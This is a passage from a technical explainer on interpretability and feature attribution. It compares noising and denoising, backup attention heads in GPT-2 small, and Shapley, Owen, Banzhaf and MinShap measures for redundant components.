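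Now suppose C is active if either A or B is. Corrupting A in the clean run has no effect while B works, so noising finds only C. Restoring either A or B brings the answer back, so denoising finds all three.

Noising a component is leave-one-out with the corrupted activation as the replacement value. Denoising matches add-one-in less closely. When an experimenter restores A, the later component C recomputes its output from A's clean activation. Under strict add-one-in, C would still be removed, so A could not affect the output. Denoising also gives C full credit, because C's clean activation already contains what A and B contributed to it. By contrast, in the earlier example of a component that reads two documents, restoring the reader alone achieved nothing because it had nothing to read.

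### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues built a method that uses this contrast to sort a network's connections. They distinguish three ways the connections into a component can combine. In an AND gate, the component needs every incoming connection. In an OR gate, any one is enough. In an ADDER gate, each connection contributes its own amount.

Noising finds all the connections of AND and ADDER gates, and denoising finds all those of OR and ADDER gates. An experimenter who runs both searches can therefore sort the connections by gate. Those found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. The two searches must return about the same number of connections, because a longer list from one would make ADDER connections look like AND or OR connections.

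To check the labels, Chen and colleagues removed one or two connections into the same component of GPT-2 small, 30 times for each component, and measured how far the model's predictions moved. The results matched what the definitions predict. For AND gates, removing two connections moved the predictions about as far as removing one. For OR gates, removing one moved them little. For ADDER gates, removing two moved them much further than removing one.

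Most methods for finding circuits use only noising and look for the smallest set of connections that still performs the task. Such a set needs only one connection from each OR gate, so the search discards the substitutes. Which connection it keeps can depend on the order of testing. Suppose A and B feed the same OR gate, and the search tests connections one at a time. If it tests A first, it discards A because B can replace it, then keeps B because B has become necessary. Testing B first would lead it to keep A instead.

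Chen and colleagues measured this arbitrariness by running each search 30 times with different random seeds. On the name-completion task, they used one method to find circuits of 1,000 connections. The noising-only circuits differed from one another in about 90 more connections than the circuits found by searching in both directions did. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models. The circuits varied with the frequency of the words in the prompts, but connections found for one frequency band generally helped with the others too. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the differences partly to redundant routes, which force the search to choose between equally good connections. Finding two circuits with different parts is therefore only weak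 evidence that there are two different mechanisms.

Searching in both directions also finds more of the model's substitute components. When Chen and colleagues removed circuits of equal size from GPT-2 small, performance fell more for circuits found by searching in both directions than for those found by noising alone. The two kinds of circuit performed about equally well in isolation, so testing a circuit that way does not reveal which substitutes it is missing.

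In the name-completion circuit, OR gates almost always joined connections from heads with the same function, while AND gates usually joined connections from heads with different functions. This fits the idea that an OR gate marks substitutes. However, the number of connections of each type depended on the search method, so these counts do not show how much of a network is redundant. One method found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while another found far more ADDER connections.

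Three types of gate are also too few to describe some systems. If a component needs any two of three incoming connections, X, Y and Z, then corrupting one does nothing and restoring one does nothing, so neither test detects any of them. A search that tests one connection at a time does worse by mislabeling two of them. If it starts with X in both directions, it discards X and then finds that Y and Z each matter. Because Y and Z appear in both lists, it labels them as an ADDER gate.

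The choice of score also affects the labels. Suppose two heads each add 1.0 to the margin. With an offset of −1.5, the answer is right only if both heads are present, so right-or-wrong scoring makes them an AND gate. With an offset of −0.5, either head is enough, so the same scoring makes them an OR gate. Scoring by the margin makes them an ADDER gate in both cases.

### The difference between noising and denoising

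Instead of sorting components into types, an experimenter can subtract one effect from the other. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give this difference a meaning using causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that asks how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular intermediate step. They show that noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), that denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE), and that

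NIE = PIE + INT

INT is the interaction between the component (A) and everything in the network that bypasses it (B), and it has the same form as I(A, B). It roughly equals the leave-one-out result minus the add-one-in result. INT is −1 for a component with a perfect substitute and 1 for a component that is useless without the others. When a correct answer requires any two of three components, INT is 0 for all three because both tests give zero.

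The choice of direction hardly matters when INT is small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how much it matters in practice by ranking every attention head by its NIE and again by its PIE. In GPT-2 small, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word from singular to plural. For name completion, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.509 when it used different names with none repeated. The correlation was even lower in larger models, falling to 0.15 for name completion in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL for the task of completing a year with a later one.

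They also prove that INT depends on how far the corruption moves the component's activation, how far it moves the rest of the network, and how much the later layers depart from simply adding the two changes. The choice of prompts therefore matters, because a corruption that changes very little can produce only a small interaction, even when many components can replace one another. Seeing the same ranking in both directions may reflect the prompts more than the network.

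The same result casts doubt on some benchmarks. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from short programs, because the right circuit is known in advance. In 99 of the 129 compiled programs that Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined, INT was zero for every component and every input. A method could score well on these networks even if it couldn't find substitutes.

In GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, each direction missed different heads. Head 9 in layer 9, one of the name-movers, raised the margin by 2.58 when restored, more than any other head. Corrupting it in the clean run lowered the margin by only 0.29, ranking it twelfth. Its INT was −2.28, so nearly all of its contribution was replaceable. Four backup heads that behave like name-movers ranked between 4th and 12th when restored, but between 15th and 128th when corrupted.

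Denoising missed the nine heads that detect repeated names. Restoring one of them alone has almost no effect, because the heads that use its output are still corrupted. Noising ranked all nine among its top 26.

A negative INT shows that something overlaps with a component but does not identify what. Three of the four backups that behave like name-movers had about the same effect whether or not the name-movers were present, so whatever can replace them lies elsewhere in the network. Other backups did respond to the removal of the name-movers. The effect of removing head 2 in layer 10 rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 2 in layer 11, which had lowered the margin by 0.36 in the intact model, now raised it by 0.24. Gong et al. and Ahmad et al. had disagreed about head 6 in layer 10. Its effect rose by 0.10, which supports the finding that it responds.

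Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure interactions in pairs and groups by removal, so a positive value marks substitutes in their results, the opposite of the sign for INT. The values were negative for all 36 pairs in which one head detects repeated names or earlier words and the other uses this information. Each head mattered less once the other was gone, as expected when one depends on the other's output.

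A negative value can also arise because some heads push towards the wrong name once others stop working. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 other heads added 1.44 to the margin while the circuit worked and subtracted 1.08 once it was ablated. The interaction between the two groups is therefore −2.52. An experimenter who looked only at the sign might wrongly conclude that the groups need each other.

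### Conditional co-ablation

An experimenter who already knows one part of a redundant system can find the rest without testing every pair. Gong and colleagues call their method for this conditional co-ablation:

1. Choose a set S of components known to do the job, such as the three name-movers.
2. Remove each other component from the intact network in turn and measure the effect.
3. Remove all of S, then remove each other component in addition and measure the effect again.
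4. Rank the components by how much their effect grew.

In symbols, the score of a component u is

growth(u) = E(removing u after S) − E(removing u alone)

E measures how far the logits move across the whole vocabulary, giving more weight to words to which the intact model assigns high probability. Calculating it does not require labels for the right answers. But E ignores the direction of the change, so a head that does more harm after the removal can rank as high as one that compensates for it.

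Gong and colleagues prove that the underlying change in the logits is exactly the sum of all the interactions between u and members of S, including those among three or more components. The method gets this sum without measuring each interaction separately. For the 141 heads that remain after setting the name-movers aside, it takes 283 runs per prompt, plus one of the intact model. Measuring only the pairwise interactions would take 567.

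The size of S matters when the output is scored as right or wrong. If any one of three components X, Y and Z is enough for a right answer, Y becomes necessary only after both X and Z are removed, because either one is enough without it. If a right answer takes any two of the three, removing X is enough to make Y necessary, but removing both X and Z makes the answer wrong with or without Y. Responsibility scores are based on the number of components that must be removed before another becomes necessary.

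Backups were easier to identify in GPT-2 small, probably because Gong and colleagues used a continuous score and the backups respond gradually. They measured success by AUC, which is how often a backup head ranks above a head that is not a backup.

| Ranking of the heads | AUC for the eight backups |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head alone | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score from the intact network | 0.665 |
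| Effect after removing the name-movers, without subtracting the earlier effect | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect | 0.941 |

Comparing the two states matters more than how the effect is measured. Gong and colleagues got an AUC of 0.938 when they calculated the change in a gradient-based score instead. The AUC was still 0.94 when they supplied only one of the three name-movers as S.

Kevin Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the name-movers, so the test may be circular. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without removing anything. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little in the intact model, and found five, three of which were on the original list. Growth recovered these five heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

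The backups become more important specifically when the name-movers are removed, rather than after any sufficiently damaging removal. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in damage to the margin, shift in the model's output and depth in the network. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

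This control also shows that the method depends on its starting set, S. Adding one unrelated head to the three name-movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. The method does not find S itself, and single ablation may not find it either, since ablating a well-backed-up component can have a small effect. Head 9 in layer 9 ranked only twelfth under noising but first under denoising, so denoising looks like a better way to choose S.

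Despite an AUC of 0.941, the ranking is also less useful at the top, where an experimenter would look. Only four of the eight documented backups were among the eight heads with the most growth, and about six were among the top 20. Removing the top eight together with the name-movers did not closely reproduce the effect of removing the documented backups. The resulting margins differed by 0.99 on average, compared with 1.24 for eight random heads. Some of the other heads may be backups that nobody had identified. When Gong and colleagues held the top eight at their intact outputs after removing the name-movers, the margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads.

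No other circuit has a comparable list of known backups, so the evidence from elsewhere is indirect. In eleven of twelve tests on GPT-2 small, with different prompts and starting sets, growth agreed with a direct measure of how much each head compensated, but the average rank correlation across the twelve was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues also tested eight other models on repeated sequences of random words. In all eight, removing the four heads most responsible for continuing the repetition did more damage when the next ten heads removed were chosen by growth than when they were chosen at random. In three of the eight, choosing those ten by ordinary single ablation did even more damage. The method works very well on the circuit with the best-documented backups, but it is still unclear how much it improves on simpler rankings in other circuits.

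### A circuit without a backup

The components behind some behaviours seem to have no substitutes. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models decide whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word such as "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for one such as "storm". The score was the average logit of about 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of nouns for things.

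In GPT-2 small and three models with three to four billion parameters, Punzo and colleagues found circuits that preserved at least 85% of the difference in score between the two kinds of sentence. Removing only the 20 highest-ranked connections from the full model left between 1% and 6% of the difference. Removing other sets of 20 highly ranked connections left at least 58%.

They then looked for backups by removing the circuit and searching the rest of the network for another. The best replacement recovered no more than 0.04% of the difference in any of the four models. When they removed only the top 20 connections and searched again, the best replacement recovered 5.6%.

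The search after removing the whole circuit is less informative than the one after removing only 20 connections. The circuits contained about 2% of the ranked connections in one model and 7% to 13% in the others, so removing a whole circuit would also have removed part of any backup that shared its connections. Removing only 20 leaves nearly everything in place, but it was enough to make the whole model lose almost all of the behaviour, so a second search could reveal little. Nothing in these networks made up for the loss of those 20 connections, whereas removing the name-movers hardly changed the margin.

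Punzo and colleagues note that the result does not rule out redundancy spread thinly over many connections, or a backup that a different score or set of sentences would reveal. The result also calls for caution because one of the most important connections removed carries the input into the first MLP layer, and much of the later processing may depend on it. Removing a shared source disables both the main route and its substitutes, so it can't show whether substitutes exist. To test for substitutes further along, an experimenter would have to leave the early connections intact and remove the later components that use them.

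## Duplicates, groups and the size of each share

Shapley values depend on whether the experimenter counts interchangeable components separately or together. Knowing which components are interchangeable is therefore not enough to determine how much credit each should get.

### Counting copies

Take again the system in which a component C reads documents, and the answer is right if C and at least one document are present. Suppose the documents are k copies of a single document, A. In a random order, C comes first with probability 1/(k + 1), and then the next component, which must be a copy, makes the answer right. If C comes later, at least one copy is already present, so C is pivotal. This gives

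C's share = k / (k + 1)

Each copy's share = 1 / (k(k + 1))

| Copies of A | C | Each copy | All copies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 9 | 9/10 | 1/90 | 1/10 |

In every row, the system needs both C and the text of A. Shapley values give the two equal credit when there is one copy of A. With nine copies, C gets nine times as much credit as all the copies together and 81 times as much as any single copy. Leave-one-out always gives C a value of 1. It gives A a value of 1 when there is one copy, and gives every copy 0 when there are two or more.

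Splitting a document can have the opposite effect. If A is cut into nine passages and the answer needs all of them, each of the ten components gets 1/10, so the passages together get 9/10. The credit for the same text can therefore range from 1/10 to 9/10, depending on how the experimenter divides the system.

Duplicates can also reverse a ranking. In *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020) give an example with three random yes-or-no features, where the outcome is "yes" if the first is "yes" and at least one of the other two is. They score a set of features by how much information it carries about the outcome. The Shapley values are 0.65 for the first feature and 0.15 for each of the others. After they add three duplicates of the first feature, each of its four copies gets 0.15 and the other two features get 0.18 each. The four copies still total about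 0.59, but a ranking by individual share now puts the most informative feature last. Catav and colleagues point out that a scientist who measures many proteins related to one suspected biological mechanism would make each of those proteins look less important.

### Adding a duplicate to an unchanged model

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that the credit can change even when the model's predictions do not. It starts with a model trained on features A, B and a perfect copy of B. A second version of the model uses B's value in place of the copy's, so it makes the same prediction for every real case. A coalition's score is the model's average prediction over all cases that match on the features in the coalition, so adding the copy to a coalition has the same effect on the score as adding B.

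Write Δ(A | B) for A's marginal contribution when B is already present, and Δ(A | ∅) for its contribution when nothing is. If the experimenter counts two features, the Shapley values are

φ(A) = 1/2 × Δ(A | ∅) + 1/2 × Δ(A | B)

φ(B) = 1/2 × Δ(B | ∅) + 1/2 × Δ(B | A)

If the experimenter counts the copy as a third feature, they become

φ(A) = 1/3 × Δ(A | ∅) + 2/3 × Δ(A | B)

φ(B) = φ(copy) = 1/3 × Δ(B | ∅) + 1/6 × Δ(B | A)

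When B is duplicated, B's information is already present when A is added in two thirds of the orders instead of half. The combined value of B and its copy is B's old value minus I(A, B)/6, where I(A, B) is the interaction between A and B. Duplicating B raises the credit for its information if A and B are substitutes and lowers it if they are complements. If their effects simply add up, the total stays the same and the two copies split it.

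Kumar and colleagues give the example of a fairness audit in which B is a sensitive characteristic and the copy is a harmless-looking feature that always matches it. Two auditors could examine the same model and report different numbers because only one counted the copy.

When scoring a coalition, an experimenter can avoid part of this problem by holding the known features fixed and filling in the others independently, instead of averaging over real cases that match. A copy that the model never uses then gets no credit and doesn't change the other features' shares. However, the model has to make predictions for impossible cases, in which B and its copy disagree. Kumar and colleagues cite work in which researchers exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so the explanations made the models look fair.

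Ablation in a fixed network is closer to this second kind of score. An idle component gets zero, even if its activation closely tracks that of an important one. Duplicates that the network can use, such as the copies of A, still change the shares.

Seiler, Mase and Owen (2022), in *What makes you unique?*, derive the same shift in weights, from 1/2 and 1/2 to 1/3 and 2/3, for a score that measures how much each variable in a database helps to identify a person. Such a database may contain near-duplicates, such as an email address and a phone number. They also consider adding a column that identifies everyone by itself, such as a row number. A variable then contributes only in orders where it comes before the row number. If the original variables are independent, each loses exactly half its Shapley value. Leave-one-out would give all the original variables zero.

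*Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (Barr, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which two features determined the right labels. Adding two features computed from them and two irrelevant ones changed the SHAP values substantially, and adding up the parts did not recover the original values. However, Barr and colleagues trained a new network on the larger set of features, so some of the change may have come from the network rather than from how SHAP divides credit.

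### Grouping and the Owen value

The simplest remedy is to treat all the copies as one component. In the system with C and nine copies of A, this leaves two components, each with a Shapley value of 1/2. Grouping helps leave-one-out too, because removing all nine copies makes the answer wrong and gives the group a value of 1. Grouping also reduces the number of coalitions from 1,024 to 4.

The results then depend on the grouping. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dimensions of Power* that scores computed with different groupings are not directly comparable, because each grouping defines a different game. A group can also score highly either because its members have a strong joint effect or because several of them matter individually.

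Copies of a document are easy to recognise, but features are often only partly redundant, so it is unclear where a group should end. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, suggest starting with one feature, adding the feature most correlated with it, measuring the loss from removing both, and continuing until every feature is in the group. With two perfect substitutes, the loss would jump from 0 to 1 at the second step. In a simulation with three features correlated at 0.95, leave-one-out understated the features' importance less as the group grew.

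The Owen value, introduced by the game theorist Guillermo Owen in 1977, assigns credit to each group and also divides it among the group's members. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes it as a Shapley value that uses only the orders in which the members of each group are next to one another. With two copies of A and the reader C, four of the six orders qualify. C is pivotal in the two where the copies come first, so it gets 1/2, and each copy gets 1/4. With k copies, C still gets 1/2 and each copy gets 1/(2k).

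The formula weights whole groups and group members separately. Suppose there are m groups, and component i's group has g members. Let Q contain all the members of q other groups, and let R contain r of the other members of i's own group. Then the Owen value is

ω(i) = Σ (q! × (m − q − 1)! / m!) × (r! × (g − r − 1)! / g!) × (v(Q + R + i) − v(Q + R)), summed over all choices of Q and R

The Owen value needs far fewer runs because it uses only coalitions in which at most one group is partly present. For twelve components in three groups of four, that is 176 of the 4,096 possible coalitions.

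The Owen value satisfies efficiency, and if every group has one member it equals the Shapley value, as *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) notes. It does not satisfy symmetry. Suppose any one of three documents is enough for a right answer, and the experimenter groups two of them because they come from the same website. The third document gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each, although all three have the same effect on every coalition. This split is reasonable if the two documents really are one source, but a mistaken grouping would shift credit for no good reason. The Winter value extends the Owen value to groups within groups, such as passages within documents within websites.

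### Asymmetric Shapley values

Sometimes the experimenter knows which component is the original and which is the copy. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, argue that symmetry is then the wrong requirement. If one feature causes another and fully determines it, an explanation might reasonably give all the credit to the cause. They replace the equal weights on orders with any weights that add up to 1. The resulting values still satisfy efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom, but they satisfy symmetry in general only when the weights are equal.

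Frye and colleagues favour root causes by using only the orders in which known causes come before their effects, and favour immediate causes by reversing that rule. The order stays random wherever the experimenter doesn't know the causal order, so the method does not require a complete causal model.

They tested it on a neural network that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They placed age, sex, native country and race before eight other features, including education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, accounting for roughly 3% of the accuracy. Sex predicts several of the later features, such as occupation and working hours, so it shares credit with them in the ordinary Shapley value. *shapr* (2025), an R and Python package, calculates asymmetric values from a partial causal order that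 the user supplies.

Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a serious limitation. They do accept that the method deals with copies, stating that a redundant copy gets zero and leaves the other features' values unchanged. The copy does get zero, but whether the other values stay the same depends on the weights. Consider the reader C, an original document and its copy, using only orders in which the original comes before the copy:

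| Order | Pivotal component |
|---|---|
| Original, copy, C | C |
| Original, C, copy | C |
| C, original, copy | Original |

With equal weights on these three orders, C gets 2/3 and the original gets 1/3. Without the copy, each would get 1/2. The experimenter can restore the equal split by weighting the orders differently, for example by using only the two in which the copy comes last. The copy gets zero even though it would replace the original perfectly if the original were lost, so its value doesn't measure whether it could take over.

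### The case for leave-one-out

A common argument for preferring the Shapley value is that it shares credit among substitutes. In *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, Williamson and Feng (2020) write that it clearly addresses the problem of correlated features, because it gives two collinear predictors the same positive value instead of zero.

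Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that description but doubt that it solves the problem. They argue that correlation distorts both measures, and that the Shapley value costs much more and is harder to interpret. Their measure of leave-one-out is the increase in squared prediction error when a feature is unavailable and the best possible predictor uses only the rest. They illustrate the argument with the model

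Y = βX₁ + γX₂ + γX₃ + … + γX_d + noise

where X₁ has a variance of 1 and the question is how important X₁ is. The features are either independent or all identical.

| Case | Coefficients | Features | Leave-one-out for X₁ | Shapley value for X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | β ≠ 0, γ = 0 | Independent | β² | β² |
| 2 | β ≠ 0, γ = 0 | Identical | 0 | β²/d |
| 3 | β = 0, γ ≠ 0 | Independent | 0 | 0 |
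| 4 | β = 0, γ ≠ 0 | Identical | 0 | (d − 1)²γ²/d |

Leave-one-out and Shapley values agree when the features are independent. In Case 2, the features are copies of one another and Y depends only on X₁, but leave-one-out gives X₁ zero because any other feature can replace it. The Shapley value of X₁ is positive but shrinks as the number of copies grows. With β = 1 and ten features, it is 0.1.

In Case 4, Y does not depend on X₁. The other d − 1 features are identical, so together they contribute (d − 1)γ times their common value, which has a variance of (d − 1)²γ². The Shapley values add up to this variance by efficiency, and each of the d features gets an equal share by symmetry. With γ = 1 and ten features, X₁ gets 8.1. The article gives the share as γ²d², which can't be right because it exceeds the total being divided. Even with the corrected share, a feature with no role in producing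 Y can have a large Shapley value.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Catav and colleagues contrast a scientist studying a disease with an engineer studying a model. To the scientist, two genes that always vary together carry the same information and are equally important, even if a particular model uses only one. The engineer wants to know which one the model uses. The Shapley value in Case 4 is appropriate for the scientist but misleading for the engineer, who can avoid the problem by ablating features in the fixed model, where X₁ has no effect on any coalition and gets zero.

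Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend a modified leave-one-out that divides the result by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In a linear model this gives β² unless the correlation is perfect. If the features are identical, the calculation becomes zero divided by zero, and Verdinelli and Wasserman think it reasonable to say that the importance of X₁ cannot be estimated. They also consider calculating leave-one-out as if the feature were independent of the others. This removes the effect of correlation but requires predictions for combinations of features that rarely or never occur, which made the estimate badly biased in one of their four simulations.

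### Objections to the axioms

Besides problems with correlation and computation, Verdinelli and Wasserman raise three objections to the Shapley axioms. The axioms refer to every possible submodel, but most submodels predict badly, and it is not obvious why their behaviour should matter. The efficiency axiom requires importance to add up, but there is little reason to expect this when features interact. Finally, Shapley values are hard to interpret. If one feature's value is ten times another's, it is unclear in what sense the feature is ten times as important, whereas leave-one-out is the loss from dropping a feature.

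The last objection is weaker for monotone right-or-wrong scores, because a Shapley value then has a plain meaning as the share of orders in which the component is pivotal. The objection about submodels is harder to answer if the complete system is the only one anyone will use. But someone deciding which features to collect needs to know about smaller sets. Williamson and Feng give the example of hospital administrators choosing measurements to predict patients' outcomes. If two measurements are interchangeable, a zero for both would be a poor guide, since the hospital should collect one of them.

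Williamson and Feng also reduce the computation needed by showing that the number of sampled subsets only has to grow in proportion to the number of observations, instead of doubling with each extra feature. Verdinelli and Wasserman reply that this could still mean refitting a model thousands of times.

Kumar and colleagues object mainly to the additivity axiom, without which the Shapley value would not be unique. They argue that the sum of two games has little meaning, and they quote the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who called the axiom "mathematically convenient". Their example is a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. Every coalition except the full one has an expected score of zero, so all the features get the same share, even if one has a much larger value than the others. The objection to adding games is weaker when the score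 is accuracy, because adding the scores for two questions just means counting right answers.

They also argue that dividing credit conflicts with the way people explain things. In an example they take from research on explanation, a beetle grows long wings if it is kept at certain temperatures and has either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. The example has the same structure as the reader C with two interchangeable documents. Leave-one-out matches the preferred explanation by crediting only the temperature, while the Shapley value gives the two mutations a third of the credit between them. But leave-one-out gives the mutations zero, which is also what it would give a gene that has nothing to do with wings.

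### Taking the minimum or the maximum

Other measures keep the marginal contributions but replace the average. Catav and colleagues take the largest contribution a component makes to any coalition. Adding a duplicate cannot change this maximum for the existing features, a property that *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) also requires. But with right-or-wrong scoring, the maximum is 1 for every component that is ever pivotal. The reader C and all nine copies of A would each score 1, so the measure separates useful components from idle ones but doesn't rank the useful ones.

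Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, take the smallest contribution instead, to find which features a model can do without. In their example, X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome Y, with random noise added at each step. The score is the variance in Y that the known features explain. It is 1 for X₁ alone, 2 for X₂ alone and 3 for X₃ alone, and adding X₁, X₂ or both to X₃ does not raise it.

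| Order | X₁ adds | X₂ adds | X₃ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₃, X₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X₂, X₁, X₃ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₂, X₃, X₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₃, X₁, X₂ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X₃, X₂, X₁ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2/6 | 5/6 | 11/6 |
| Minimum (MinShap) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three Shapley values are positive, although a predictor needs only X₃. The minimum correctly identifies X₃, as does leave-one-out, which gives 0, 0 and 1.

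MinShap is designed to agree with leave-one-out in this way. Zheng and Raskutti assume null monotonicity, which means that a feature that adds nothing to some coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. Under this assumption, the minimum is zero exactly when leave-one-out is zero. MinShap may have a statistical advantage because it keeps a feature only if it helps in every sampled order, while leave-one-out relies on a single comparison, which may show a gain by chance.

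In simulations with 20 features and 3,000 observations, MinShap selected features more consistently than leave-one-out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between the sets chosen in two simulations was 0.98 for MinShap and 0.71 for leave-one-out with a mostly linear model, and 0.78 and 0.74 with a nonlinear one. Repeating leave-one-out on random halves of the data made it about as consistent as MinShap, but took much longer. With small samples, MinShap missed more of the relevant features, and leave-one-out was more accurate overall.

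MinShap can also discard too many features. With random forests on California house prices, it kept only income, latitude and longitude, while leave-one-out kept seven of the eight features. MinShap's selection gave a prediction error about 8% higher.

The method has a more basic limit when features are exact substitutes. If either A or B is enough for a right answer, each adds nothing when the other is present but is needed when the other is absent. Null monotonicity therefore holds, and both have a minimum of 0, but dropping both makes the answer wrong. The method is meant to find the smallest set of features that predicts as well as the full set. Zheng and Raskutti assume that there is only one such set, but here there are two, A alone and B alone.

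Null monotonicity fails when components work only in combination. If the right answer requires both A and B, A adds 0 on its own but 1 when B is present, so its minimum contribution is 0 even though removing it makes the answer wrong. With a monotone right-or-wrong score, a component's minimum can be above 0 only if the component is pivotal in every order. It must produce the right answer alone, and the others must be unable to produce it together. MinShap is therefore a poor fit for most systems scored this way. Zheng and Raskutti suggest applying it to attention heads and circuits but have not yet tested it there. They warn that strong redundancy, interactions or reorganisation after ablation may violate the assumption.

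A zero from either leave-one-out or MinShap therefore justifies removing at most one component. With leave-one-out, the experimenter can remove a component whose value is zero, measure the others again in the smaller system, and repeat until none of the remaining values is zero. In the system with nine copies of A, this procedure removes eight copies. The ninth then has a leave-one-out value of 1 and stays. Which copy remains depends only on the order of removal.

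## Other measures for yes-or-no outcomes

Game theorists and computer scientists have devised other measures for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a bill passes. Some can distinguish between systems with identical Shapley values, but the credits they assign usually do not add up to the outcome.

### Voting games and the Banzhaf index

Naudot and colleagues define a voting game as one with a monotone score that can only be 0 or 1. A system scored as right or wrong is a voting game on any question where adding a component never turns a right answer wrong. In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik applied the Shapley value to voting games, and the result is called the Shapley-Shubik index. In Serrano's parliament, the big party's index is 1/3 because it is pivotal in 1/3 of the orders.

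The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in the 1960s, counts coalitions instead of orders. A component is critical to a coalition if adding it turns the answer from wrong to right. The index is the share of coalitions of the other components to which it is critical:

β(i) = (1/2^(n − 1)) × Σ (v(S + i) − v(S)), summed over all coalitions S that lack i

In the earlier systems with three interchangeable components, each component has a Shapley value of 1/3, but its Banzhaf index depends on how many components a right answer requires. For any one component, the other two form four coalitions: the empty one, each component alone, and both together. If one component is enough, a component is critical only when it joins the empty coalition, so its Banzhaf index is 1/4. If two are required, it is critical when it joins either of the others alone, so its index is 1/2. If all three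 are required, it is critical only when it joins both, so its index is again 1/4.

These values add up to 3/4, 3/2 and 3/4 instead of 1. Dividing each value by the total would make them add up to 1, but every component would then get 1/3 again.

Both indices can be calculated from the probability that a component is critical. Suppose each of the other components is present with probability p, independently of the rest, and let I(p) be the probability that component i is critical. The Banzhaf index is I(1/2). Kalai and Lifshitz cite a result by Guillermo Owen that the Shapley value is the average of I(p) over all p from 0 to 1. Add-one-in is I(0) and leave-one-out is I(1). For the three systems, I(p) is (1 − p)² if any one component is enough for a right answer, 2p(1 − p) if two are needed, and p² if all three are needed. Each formula averages 1/3 over p, so the Shapley value of each component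 is 1/3 in all three systems.

*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) describes every semivalue as a weighted average of I(p). Only equal weights, which give the Shapley value, satisfy efficiency. A weighted Banzhaf value uses a single p, which need not be 1/2.

The choice of p can determine the result. Kalai and Lifshitz imagine an election with n voters. The majority decides unless the gap between the two sides is smaller than n^(2/3), in which case one voter, the judge, decides. With a million voters, that limit is 10,000. If everyone votes by tossing a coin, the gap is usually around 1,000, so the judge almost always decides and has a Banzhaf index close to 1. But the judge matters only if p is between about 0.495 and 0.505, so the judge's Shapley value is about 0.01.

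The Banzhaf index could be nearly uninformative for a fragile network. Inception-v3, for example, fails after losing about a tenth of its filters, so almost no coalition with half of them would give right answers, and nearly every filter would have an index close to zero. A weighted Banzhaf value with p = 0.95 would be more informative.

The Banzhaf index is easier to estimate than the Shapley value. An experimenter can score one set of random coalitions and use it for every component, subtracting the average score of the coalitions without the component from the average score of those with it. Sarpe and colleagues also describe the index as more robust to noise. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) tested how stable rankings of training examples are when the score changes. On handwritten digits, the Banzhaf value had a robustness of 0.57, compared with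 0.17 for the Shapley value. The advantage was much smaller on some other datasets, such as 0.70 against 0.65 on a dataset for classifying irises.

Naudot and colleagues also describe measures of how much adding one more component helps, regardless of which component it is. One is the average score of all coalitions of size c minus the average for size c − 1. For c = 1, 2 and 3, the values are 1, 0, 0 if any one component is enough for a right answer, 0, 1, 0 if it takes two, and 0, 0, 1 if it takes all three. The values add up to the whole gain and distinguish the three systems, but they assign no credit to individual components. For the reader C with documents A and B, they are 0, 2/3 and 1/3, which do not show that C matters more than either document.

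### Degree of responsibility

Leave-one-out resembles a common test of causation, which asks whether the outcome would still have happened without the supposed cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no voter passes this test, because changing one vote would not change the winner. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, count how many other votes would have to change first. They define a component's degree of responsibility as

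1 / (k + 1)

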